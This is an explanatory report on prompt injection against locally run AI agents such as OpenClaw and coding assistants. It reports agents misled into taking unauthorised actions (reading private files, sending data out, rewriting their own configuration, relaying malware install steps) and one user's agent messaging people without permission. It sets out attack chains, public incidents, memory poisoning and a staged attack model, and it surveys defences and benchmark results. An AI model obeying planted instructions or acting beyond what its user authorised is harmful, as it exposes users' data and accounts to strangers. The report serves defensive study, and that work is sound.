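# Prompt injection against locally run AI agents, and the case for operating-system and network limits alongside application fixes

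## How an agent on a personal computer works and how outside text can misdirect it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tools in a loop until a task is done. The tools are software functions that read a file, search the web, run a command or send an email, for example. Some agents run on their maker's servers, and others run on the user's own computer. The local ones include coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex CLI and general assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source project that appeared in November 2025 and can work across a person's files, email, calendar and online accounts. People install these programs for that access, which also makes them worth attacking. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and a stranger who plants instructions in a web page or an email can sometimes get the agent to carry them out. Security researchers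 call this prompt injection.

### The agent loop

Products differ in their features, but the core is simple. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reduces open-source agents like OpenClaw to one generic algorithm. Most of the algorithm's steps are carried out by the application, the program around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and asks the user for approval.

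1. The application waits for an event, such as a message from the user or a scheduled task.
2. It gathers context: the history of the session, relevant notes from long-term memory, the agent's configured identity, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. (A skill is a written guide to doing something with tools, often downloaded from a third party.) It composes these into a system prompt, puts the user's request after it, and so starts a message list.
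3. It sends the list to the model, which returns the next piece of output. The application appends that output to the list.
4. If the output is a tool call, a structured request such as reading a file or fetching a page, the application runs the tool and appends the result to the list.
5. It returns to step 3, until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.
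6. It shows the user the final response.

Pirch and colleagues illustrate this with a request to document next week's weather in a spreadsheet. The application assembles a list containing descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools and a stored note of where the user lives. The model outputs a request for the forecast, which the application fetches and adds to the list. Using the longer list, the model then outputs a request for the application to write the file.

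In their notation, step 3 is x ← LLM(M), where M is the message list and x is the next output. M is the model's only input, and it contains the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the tools have brought back from outside, one after another. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the same arrangement in Codex CLI, a commercial product, where each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, with the latest output and tool results added at the end.

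This single stream of text, called the context window, has a maximum length. When a session exceeds that length, the application replaces the messages with a shorter summary. Pirch and colleagues treat this step as sensitive because planted text can pass into the agent's stored memory and influence its actions long after the original page is gone.

### What "local" means

A local agent acts on the user's machine, usually with the user's permissions, wherever the model is hosted. Codex CLI starts processes on the user's computer but sends its prompts over the internet to a model on a server. Other setups run the model on the user's hardware as well.

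Running the model locally keeps prompts off a provider's servers, which improves privacy, but it does not protect against injection. The malicious text arrives in a web page and takes effect through the agent's tools, so the attack does not need to pass through the provider. An OpenClaw agent needs local files, account credentials and access keys to be useful, and it has them whichever model it uses. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) says that such an agent inherits the trust and risk of the machine and of every identity it can use, and advises against running it on an ordinary workstation. The Dutch data protection authority similarly warned the public in February 2026 that running a system locally does not by itself make it secure, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse*.

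Self-hosting the model can even increase the risk. Home hardware limits the model's size, and *Prompt injection*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, warns that smaller and older models are markedly easier to steer. It also describes a fault specific to some self-hosted model servers, which can mistake certain strings in ordinary text for the markers that separate one speaker from another. A fetched web page could then pass off its own text as a system message. OpenClaw strips those strings from outside content before the model receives it, and the large hosted providers do their own filtering.

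*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-hosted copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent handles. With no defence in place, the attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time, averaged over three runs. This shows that self-hosting does not by itself prevent prompt injection, but the rate is limited evidence about agents in general because it comes from one weak model and a fixed set of attacks.

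### Direct and indirect injection

Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a passage into French, would instead obey an instruction inside the passage. In September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that it mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending the result to the model. The injection is direct when the hostile text comes from the person typing.

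*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user. When an application fetches documents for the model, anyone who can write a document the application is likely to fetch can give the model instructions. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. An attacker might leave text on a web page or in a code repository and wait, or email it to a victim whose assistant processes the inbox. In the paper's test of the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on an open page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

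An attacker can also trick the user into copying text and pasting it into the chat. This falls between direct and indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in the user's own turn although the user did not write it. A defence that treats everything the user submits as trusted will treat this text as trusted too.

Indirect prompt injection is the main concern for a local agent, since its owner has little reason to attack their own computer. Restricting who may message the agent does not prevent it. OpenClaw's developers say that even if only the owner can message the agent, any search result, email, attachment or pasted log it reads can contain instructions.

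Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to break its maker's rules about what it may produce. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as something that only embarrasses the model vendor. However, an indirect injection usually harms the user.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

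Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL injection can be prevented in a way that prompt injection cannot. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types SQL where the form expects a name can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer gives the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the query before it fills the blank, so nothing in the text can become a command.

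Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting because in each case one channel carries both commands and data. Software developers fixed SQL injection by structurally separating the two, not by getting better at recognizing malicious queries. They could do this because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values. Ordinary language has no comparable boundary between commands and data, and AI developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

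In 2022 Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs and treat them differently. One version of GPT-3 already had two such fields, but injection through the data field still worked. Days after naming the attack, he admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

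Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar judgement in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that a model has no inherent category of "data" or "instruction". It only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens so far. On this view, training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is.

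Models receive labels for who is speaking, but the style of a text can outweigh its label. Codex CLI, for instance, assigns each item in its initial prompt a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role it was assigning to a piece of text. They used the same passages under different labels so that the classifiers could not rely on style. When they then gave the model text whose style and label disagreed, the role it assigned internally mostly matched the style. Text that sounded like a user registered as a user's even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 per cent where it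 was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot repeat it on closed commercial models, but it gives a plausible mechanism for what Willison and the NCSC had described without such access.

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the distinction into a model's architecture, uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part, and the model scores well if it obeys in the first case and ignores it in the second. According to Narisetty and colleagues, earlier measurements of this sort found that current models keep no usable separation and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates one. The claim that today's models cannot tell the two apart is well supported, but none of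 this proves that separation is impossible in principle.

### The confused deputy

A model that follows the wrong instruction does harm only because the agent has the power to act on it. Computer security has called this problem the "confused deputy" since 1988, when Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*. It tells what he called a nearly true story from a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

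The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The compiler was acting for two parties and could not specify whose authority it was using at a given moment. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Hardy proposed that each party give the compiler a capability instead of a bare file name. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so the compiler could not use its own authority to carry out a user's request.

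A local agent is in much the same position. A web page cannot access the user's documents, but the agent reading the page can. When a tool call opens a private file, the operating system's check passes, as it did for the compiler, because the agent runs under the user's account and that account may open the file.

David C's argument rests on a limit of the analogy, which is that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. Hardy's compiler ran correct code and mishandled a single file name, whereas an attacker's text can change the task an agent carries out. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises judging an injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

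### From a web page to a stolen file

Willison's 2025 essay gives three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could control), and it has some way to send information out. If any one is missing, the theft fails, whatever the model does. A tool that loads images or requests web addresses can meet the third condition, because the request itself can carry information out. Users also create all three conditions without planning to, because they add tools one at a time. An email tool alone gives the agent access to private messages and lets any stranger send it text.

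The conditions apply only to data theft. An agent misdirected by injected text could delete files or alter its own saved instructions without any way to send data out. Microsoft's researchers list corrupted memory and a compromised host machine as risks alongside leaked data.

Suppose a user asks a local agent to summarise a web page. The application builds a message list from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request. The model first outputs a tool call to fetch the page. The application fetches it and appends its text to the list. That text contains a passage written for the agent, perhaps in a form the browser does not display.

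The model now receives the list again. If it treats the passage as content, it writes a summary and the loop ends. If it treats the passage as an instruction, its next output is a tool call to read a private file. The call is a well-formed request for a tool the agent may use, so the application runs it and appends the file's contents to the list, unless a rule or approval prompt intervenes. In the next round, the model issues another call that sends the contents out, and then it writes the summary. How much of this the user can see depends on the application. Pirch and colleagues note that many agents show only part of the exchange.

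How often an agent follows injected instructions depends on the model and the attacker's skill. Ye and colleagues tested nearly the same scenario, with an agent that had a command line, a local file of secrets and a page to summarise. On OpenAI models released in 2025 (the gpt-oss, o4-mini and GPT-5 families), plain injections succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, except on the small gpt-oss-20b, where 26 per cent succeeded. Injections designed to exploit the confusion over roles succeeded in 56 to 70 per cent of attempts on every model tested. In June 2025 Willison had written that there was "a very good chance" a model would follow a planted instruction, which still looks about right for competent attacks but is too pessimistic for crude ones on those newer models.

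### Where a defence can sit

The attack could fail at several points. The earliest is when the model reads the planted passage and does not follow it. Model-level defences try to make this more likely through training, prompting, or classifiers that screen the text for injections.

The application comes next and decides what text reaches the model and which tool calls to run. Its developers can patch a fault, filter commands or ask the user to approve risky actions. They can also redesign the program so that text from strangers never affects how its powerful tools are used.

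The operating system runs beneath the application and handles every attempt to open a file or start a program. It can hold the agent in a sandbox, a confined environment that restricts which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach. A virtual machine also confines the agent, with stronger isolation. On the network, an egress control limits where the agent can send data outside the computer, often by using a list of permitted destinations, called an allowlist, and refusing all others. Because the agent cannot leak a password or key it was never given, the choice of which ones to give it affects all of these controls.

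Many current agents rely on the upper layers. Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-style programs the model, tool execution, memory and file access share one zone of trust, with no separate reference monitor (a small, tamper-proof component that checks every access against a policy) beneath them. Some of the security policy is written in the prompt, where later text can override it. Pirch and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the model's output and that the protections must hold anyway. OpenClaw's developers place more trust in the model. They call choosing a strong one the "first and cheapest layer" and back it with hard limits against any damage the owner could not accept.

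The layers also work from different information. The model receives both the user's request and the page's text, so it could notice that summarizing the page does not require opening a tax return, but nothing forces it to act on that. An operating system or firewall can block an action every time, but it bases that decision only on a file path or network address. If its rules let the agent read a folder and connect to a mail server for the user, an attacker who misdirects the agent can use the same access.

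## Attacks on local agents that are on the public record

Ye and colleagues measured their high success rates in a laboratory. Tests like theirs show how easily an attack works, but not whether anyone attempts it. Other researchers attack products that people use and report the flaws to the makers, which proves that the products were vulnerable but not that any criminal knew of the flaws. Most of the evidence of attacks that reached real users concerns third-party skills and software packages that people install into their agents. For email, tool servers and saved memory, the public record consists mainly of demonstrations and laboratory work. Live web pages contain thousands of planted instructions, but few are designed for theft.

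### The skill that used the agent as a messenger

OpenClaw loads a skill's text into the context window and treats it as if the owner had written it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how an attacker exploited this with a skill called "yahoofinance" on ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. The skill looked like a tool for stock prices but had no financial function. Its text claimed that a separate utility, which was actually malware, had to be installed first, and gave directions for doing so on Windows or macOS.

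The agent only had to relay the directions, which the model treated as trusted text and presented to the user as an ordinary prerequisite. A user who trusted the agent would then run the program, letting the attacker execute code on the machine. The agent made no dangerous tool call, so OpenClaw's command filter had nothing to check. A sandbox around the agent would not have helped either, since the user ran the malware outside it. The attacker hosted the malware on other sites, so a scanner that read only the skill's files would not have found it.

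Other accounts did the same thing on a larger scale. One published more than 300 malicious skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports almost 7,000 downloads of that account's skills. Twelve of them pointed to the same download as "yahoofinance", so the two accounts probably belonged to one campaign. The malware scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills by early February and found malicious characteristics in hundreds. Those hundreds include skills that were only carelessly written, so the count overstates the number of attacks.

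OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. This helped, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them. In November, Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reported a much higher total from the security company Acronis.

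### Poisoned packages for coding agents

Coding agents have the same weakness, because developers install skills and plugins for them from public repositories. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that since July 2026 an attacker has been publishing fake "improved" copies of popular skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Installing or using one runs a bundled program that steals passwords. The company AIR Security found 487 public repositories still carrying the malware on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to add the malware to them. One fake skill that had passed three separate security audits was still on a marketplace.

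A scan at publication can also miss malicious code added to a skill later. In August the security company Zenity described attackers who cloned useful skills and later added code to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of these clones. The number of victims could be far smaller, because some downloads may predate the malicious code and one person or automated system can download a skill many times.

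In September attackers compromised two packages from MemTensor, a legitimate supplier, by exploiting the system that published its releases. One of the packages was a memory plugin for OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) lists cloud keys, code-hosting tokens and other access keys among the things the altered versions stole.

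These campaigns attacked users of local agents, but most were not prompt injection. The fake Claude Code skills and the MemTensor plugin ran ordinary malicious code, which would have run even if the model had ignored every planted instruction. The "Yahoofinance" attack, by contrast, depended on the model treating what it read as true.

### Planted instructions on the live web

Two teams have searched the web for injections aimed at any AI system that reads the page. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and headers. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 per cent of them.

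The main conflict on these pages is between site owners and the companies whose programs collect their text. An injection could count towards more than one aim. More than half, 8,469, were meant to make the model produce garbage. Another 4,093 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were traps for detecting bots. Only 157 were meant to get a damaging command run, and 13 to obtain secrets or a system prompt.

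Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 laboratory trials on 13 models to find out whether such text works. The highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, among smaller models given a page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the page kept its structure. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that crude injections rarely succeed against newer models. The trials provide little evidence about a skilled attacker who writes for one particular agent.

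Google scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of two to three billion pages a month, and reached a similar view of the attackers' skill. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts at data theft, including one that was plainly a site owner's experiment. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute figure for it, so the rise could be from a low base.

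A few live injections have criminal aims. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint described ten, with goals that included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. In the same article, Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint noted that the harm depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. A local agent with command-line access is high-risk by that measure.

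### Demonstrations on products in use

In July 2026 a team from the company Intezer demonstrated an attack on Kiro, Amazon's coding program. According to Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), hidden text on a web page made the agent rewrite its own configuration file. Kiro then started a tool server (a separate program that gives an agent extra tools) that the attacker had chosen, and it ran with the developer's privileges. Amazon fixed the fault in version 0.11.130.

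This type of fault was already known. Willison's August 2025 round-up of work by the researcher Johann Rehberger, *The Summer of Johann*, noted that several attacks on coding agents had used a permitted file write to change the agent's settings and give it more dangerous tools. Adversa AI notes that Rehberger had also reported earlier on how Kiro handled the same configuration file.

Adversa AI lists two faults in Cursor, another coding program, that let injected text from a tool server or a poisoned search result run code on the user's computer without the user clicking anything. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Attacks using them overwrote part of Cursor's sandbox.

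Adversa AI researchers demonstrated an attack that begins with a request to review a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository). One click on a crafted link could install a malicious tool server, because Cursor's confirmation box let the attacker push the relevant command out of view. A more resistant model would not have prevented the attack, because the fault was in what the confirmation box showed the user. The attack still worked in Cursor 3.9.8 at the end of July.

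Zenity presented attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Calcalist reports. These assistants work inside a browser where the user is already logged in to many accounts. The attack on Claude in Chrome needed only one prepared email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox. According to Notebookcheck, it then copied out the contents of Gmail, shared the victim's whole Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. It worked even in the mode that asks the user before acting. Zenity had reported individual faults to the vendors. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

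### Four demonstrations in ten days

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. She argued that all four had exposed the same flaw. Adversa AI lists the subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connections to outside accounts, poisoned memory, and forged clicks by browser extensions. That list seems to count one demonstration twice, because the Claude for Chrome attack was itself a forged click.

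Manifold Security found that attack. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click was genuine, so any other extension in the browser could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had let Claude act without asking, this happened silently. Manifold told Anthropic on 21 May. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, the fault remained in the version released on 7 July, after eight updates had left the relevant code unchanged.

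Adversa AI says that the entry point in all four cases was content the agent read. This is wrong about the forged click, which involved no planted text and needed a hostile extension already in the browser. Like prompt injection, the forged click is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its access, here to the user's mail. It needs a different fix, because Anthropic can make its extension verify a click, but no one has an equivalent check for whether a sentence is an instruction.

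*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) discusses another July demonstration, which did depend on planted text. Ayush Paul used a web page to make Claude's ordinary chat service reveal what it remembered about a user. Anthropic had anticipated such leaks and restricted which addresses the fetching tool could visit, but Paul found a gap in the restriction. The service is hosted, so the attack did not touch anyone's local files, but a local agent that keeps notes and fetches pages also combines memory with web access.

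### Injections that wait in memory

An attacker can also write to the memory that Paul's attack read, so that the injection returns in later sessions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an August 2026 Forcepoint analysis of how hidden text on a page can become a stored "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later.

Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* demonstrates an attack on Claude's saved memory. The target is a real product, but again a hosted one. The author reported the attack to Anthropic in March 2026. The ticket was closed as a safety issue, and he was referred to a different address but heard nothing back. He found Opus 4.7 more robust than earlier models.

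The broader evidence comes from laboratories. Adversa AI summarises a July 2026 paper on GhostWriter, an attack that enters an agent's memory through tool results and takes effect later. The researchers tried it on five agents and four models, and tested a defence that applies different policies to what an agent may remember. This kind of attack is hard to investigate because the harmful action may come weeks after the agent reads the page that caused it.

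### A staged model of attacks

Memory matters in Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, because it lets an attack last. They argue that the comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, since SQL injection mostly threatens a database while an injected agent can use every tool it has. They call the hostile prompts "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages:

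1. *Initial access.* The attacker's text enters the context window.
2. *Privilege escalation.* The text persuades the model to do things it would normally refuse, which is jailbreaking.
3. *Reconnaissance.* The hijacked model looks for what it can reach. In a conventional attack this comes before the break-in.
4. *Persistence.* The text gets into memory or into documents that the agent will retrieve again.
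5. *Command and control.* The attacker can send the agent new instructions.
6. *Lateral movement.* The attack spreads to other applications, devices or users.
7. *Actions on objective.* The attacker steals data, makes a transaction or runs code.

An attacker can skip stages, and the second stage is often unnecessary with a local agent. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that entry alone may be enough if the injected request is something the model would do anyway. Opening a file and sending an email are both requests of this kind.

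The paper applies the model to 36 studies and incidents from about three years and concludes that attacks have grown from three stages to five. It gives the number that pass through at least four stages as 21 in the abstract but 15 in the introduction. The cases are prominent ones and include both research and real incidents, so the trend may partly reflect researchers building more elaborate demonstrations. The model is more useful for finding places to interrupt an attack than for measuring this trend. For example, an egress control could block the last stage even after every defence against the first had failed.

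### What users and developers report

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* 2026) studied the security concerns of OpenClaw users. From more than 25,000 Reddit posts published between January and July 2026, they kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. They added 180 security issues from the project's GitHub page, where its developers track faults. They then matched each report to entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which gave 521 matches.

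Poor access control was the largest group, at 35 per cent. It includes control interfaces left open to the internet and agents with more permissions than they needed. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18 per cent and injection 17 per cent. The injection group covers ordinary failures to validate input as well as prompt injection. In one complaint from the access control group, a user said OpenClaw had begun sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, but did not mention an attacker.

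The Reddit comments also contained 543 suggestions for protection. The most common, at 27 per cent, was to give the agent access only to what it needs, followed by isolating it in a container or virtual machine at 17 per cent. Human approval and network restrictions each made up 10 per cent. These percentages measure how often practitioners recommend each protection, not whether it works.

Akhond and colleagues treat all of these as reported concerns and did not confirm that anyone could exploit them. The 470 security advisories that researchers had filed against OpenClaw by mid-April 2026 also call for caution, because they document faults in the program rather than break-ins.

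### Attacks that nobody records

A user may not notice a successful injection, because they still get the summary they asked for. Logs might reveal the extra tool calls, but some OpenClaw users said on Reddit that they had no logs. Akhond and colleagues cite a GitHub issue in which weak auditing had made injection harder to detect, and the developers responded by improving the logs.

Even a victim who discovers a theft may not trace it to the agent, because a stolen access key works the same way whether it leaked through a planted web page, a malicious package or a phishing email.

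The web scans also have gaps. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and no public crawl covers private email or company repositories, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would put the injection. Google's researchers began by searching for well-known phrases, so they could have missed injections with unusual wording.

Some of the errors instead exaggerate the threat. Many of the companies that publish these findings sell protection for agents and gain from alarming results, and they tend to report download counts because they cannot count infections. Nobody has published figures for both how many people run local agents and how many of them were attacked, so the risk to an ordinary user can't be estimated from the public record.

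## The case for making the model resist injected instructions

Suppose a user asks a local agent to email last month's invoices to their accountant, and one invoice contains a planted note that the accountant's address has changed. If the agent acts on the note, it sends the invoices to a stranger, using a folder and a mail account it has permission to use. File permissions and a firewall that allows access to the user's mail server would not stop this, because only the recipient is wrong, and detecting that requires knowing what the user meant.

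The strongest argument for model-level defences is that the model can compare the planted note with the user's request. The user could also catch the wrong address if the agent asked for approval, but only by checking every message carefully.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as when they ask it to install a program using the guide in the program's repository or to do what a colleague's email requests. An application could tell the model to ignore all such instructions, but that rule would be a poor substitute for the model's judgement about which ones to follow.

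The "yahoofinance" skill was a real attack that neither a command filter nor a sandbox would have caught, and the model was the best place to stop it. The skill required a separate download, which is odd for a stock-price tool, and a model that recognized this could have warned the user.

Models are getting better at this kind of judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in realistic workplace programs, where instructions were ambiguous and permissions complicated, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. The rate of outcomes that the user had not wanted or authorised fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 3.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 6.8 per cent.

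Another OpenAI test, closer to prompt injection, gave the agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions 52 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, so the 52 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary use.

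### How developers build resistance

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. They give it conversations in which sources conflict, such as a tool result that contradicts the higher-ranked user, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Early versions gave weak protection. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means that every attack succeeded. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests one reason, which is that a model may judge a text's source by how it sounds and disregard its label.

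The application can help by marking outside text as data. Spotlighting adds markers to that text or transforms all of it, so the model can tell it from the user's words. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both techniques only change the prompt, so a developer can use them with any model.

StruQ and SecAlign, two research defences, also retrain the model. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate fields and trains the model to follow only the instruction. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to the same injected text, one that follows the injection and one that ignores it, and trains the model to prefer the second.

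Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by fine-tuning it on examples of them. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information, placed them in a large set of realistic scenarios, and fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. It reported a lower attack success rate with no significant loss on normal tasks.

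OpenAI has since automated more of this work. Its paper *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's existing methods of searching for weaknesses did not scale, and that its latest models already scored near the maximum on the common robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. It used this approach in training GPT-6 Astra.

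A classifier is a separate model that can check a web page before the main model reads it, or check the agent's output before the application acts on it. Google trains classifiers on synthetic attacks, including likely variations of known ones, and adds deterministic checks on tool calls. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model. However, a classifier built on a language model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to inject instructions into it too.

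Published scores can make a classifier look better than it is. Attention Tracker, which checks a model's internal attention for signs of injection, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text, but a detector in use also needs a cut-off score for flagging text as an attack. Narisetty and colleagues report that Attention Tracker missed 69 per cent of attacks on one benchmark, and all of them once the attacker adapted to it.

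### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Many come from the developers' own tests, and others from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that makes automated attack tools. The benchmark's 2026 version has 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, with goals such as stealing data, destroying it or making unauthorised payments. The score is the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts.

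The table gives the main figures since February 2026. The figures for Anthropic's models come from reports on the company's cards by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). The figures for OpenAI's models come from the Astra card, TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*) and Cross (2026) (*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). OpenAI usually publishes the percentage of attacks that fail, so in those cases the attack success rate in the table is 100 minus that percentage.

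| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
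| Claude Opus 4.8 (first half of 2026) | 129 browser environments, adaptive attacker, without safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
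| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Rate per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Rate per attempt | 2.87% | Cross |

Successive models show large improvements when they take the same test. On OpenAI's test, Astra's rate is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0 per cent, about three times Astra's, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 5.5 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls the model the company's most robust yet on the external injection benchmark. Its rate would therefore be below 2.0 per cent if the benchmark stayed the same.

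Attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21 per cent of the time in OpenAI's internal test, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5 per cent of Gray Swan's scenarios. The extra attempts explain only part of the gap, because 15 independent attempts at 0.21 per cent would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. The attacks also differ. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red in the internal test, so that score partly measures how well Astra learned to resist its training opponent. Gray Swan's result is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but its attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, and nobody adjusted them to Astra's weaknesses.

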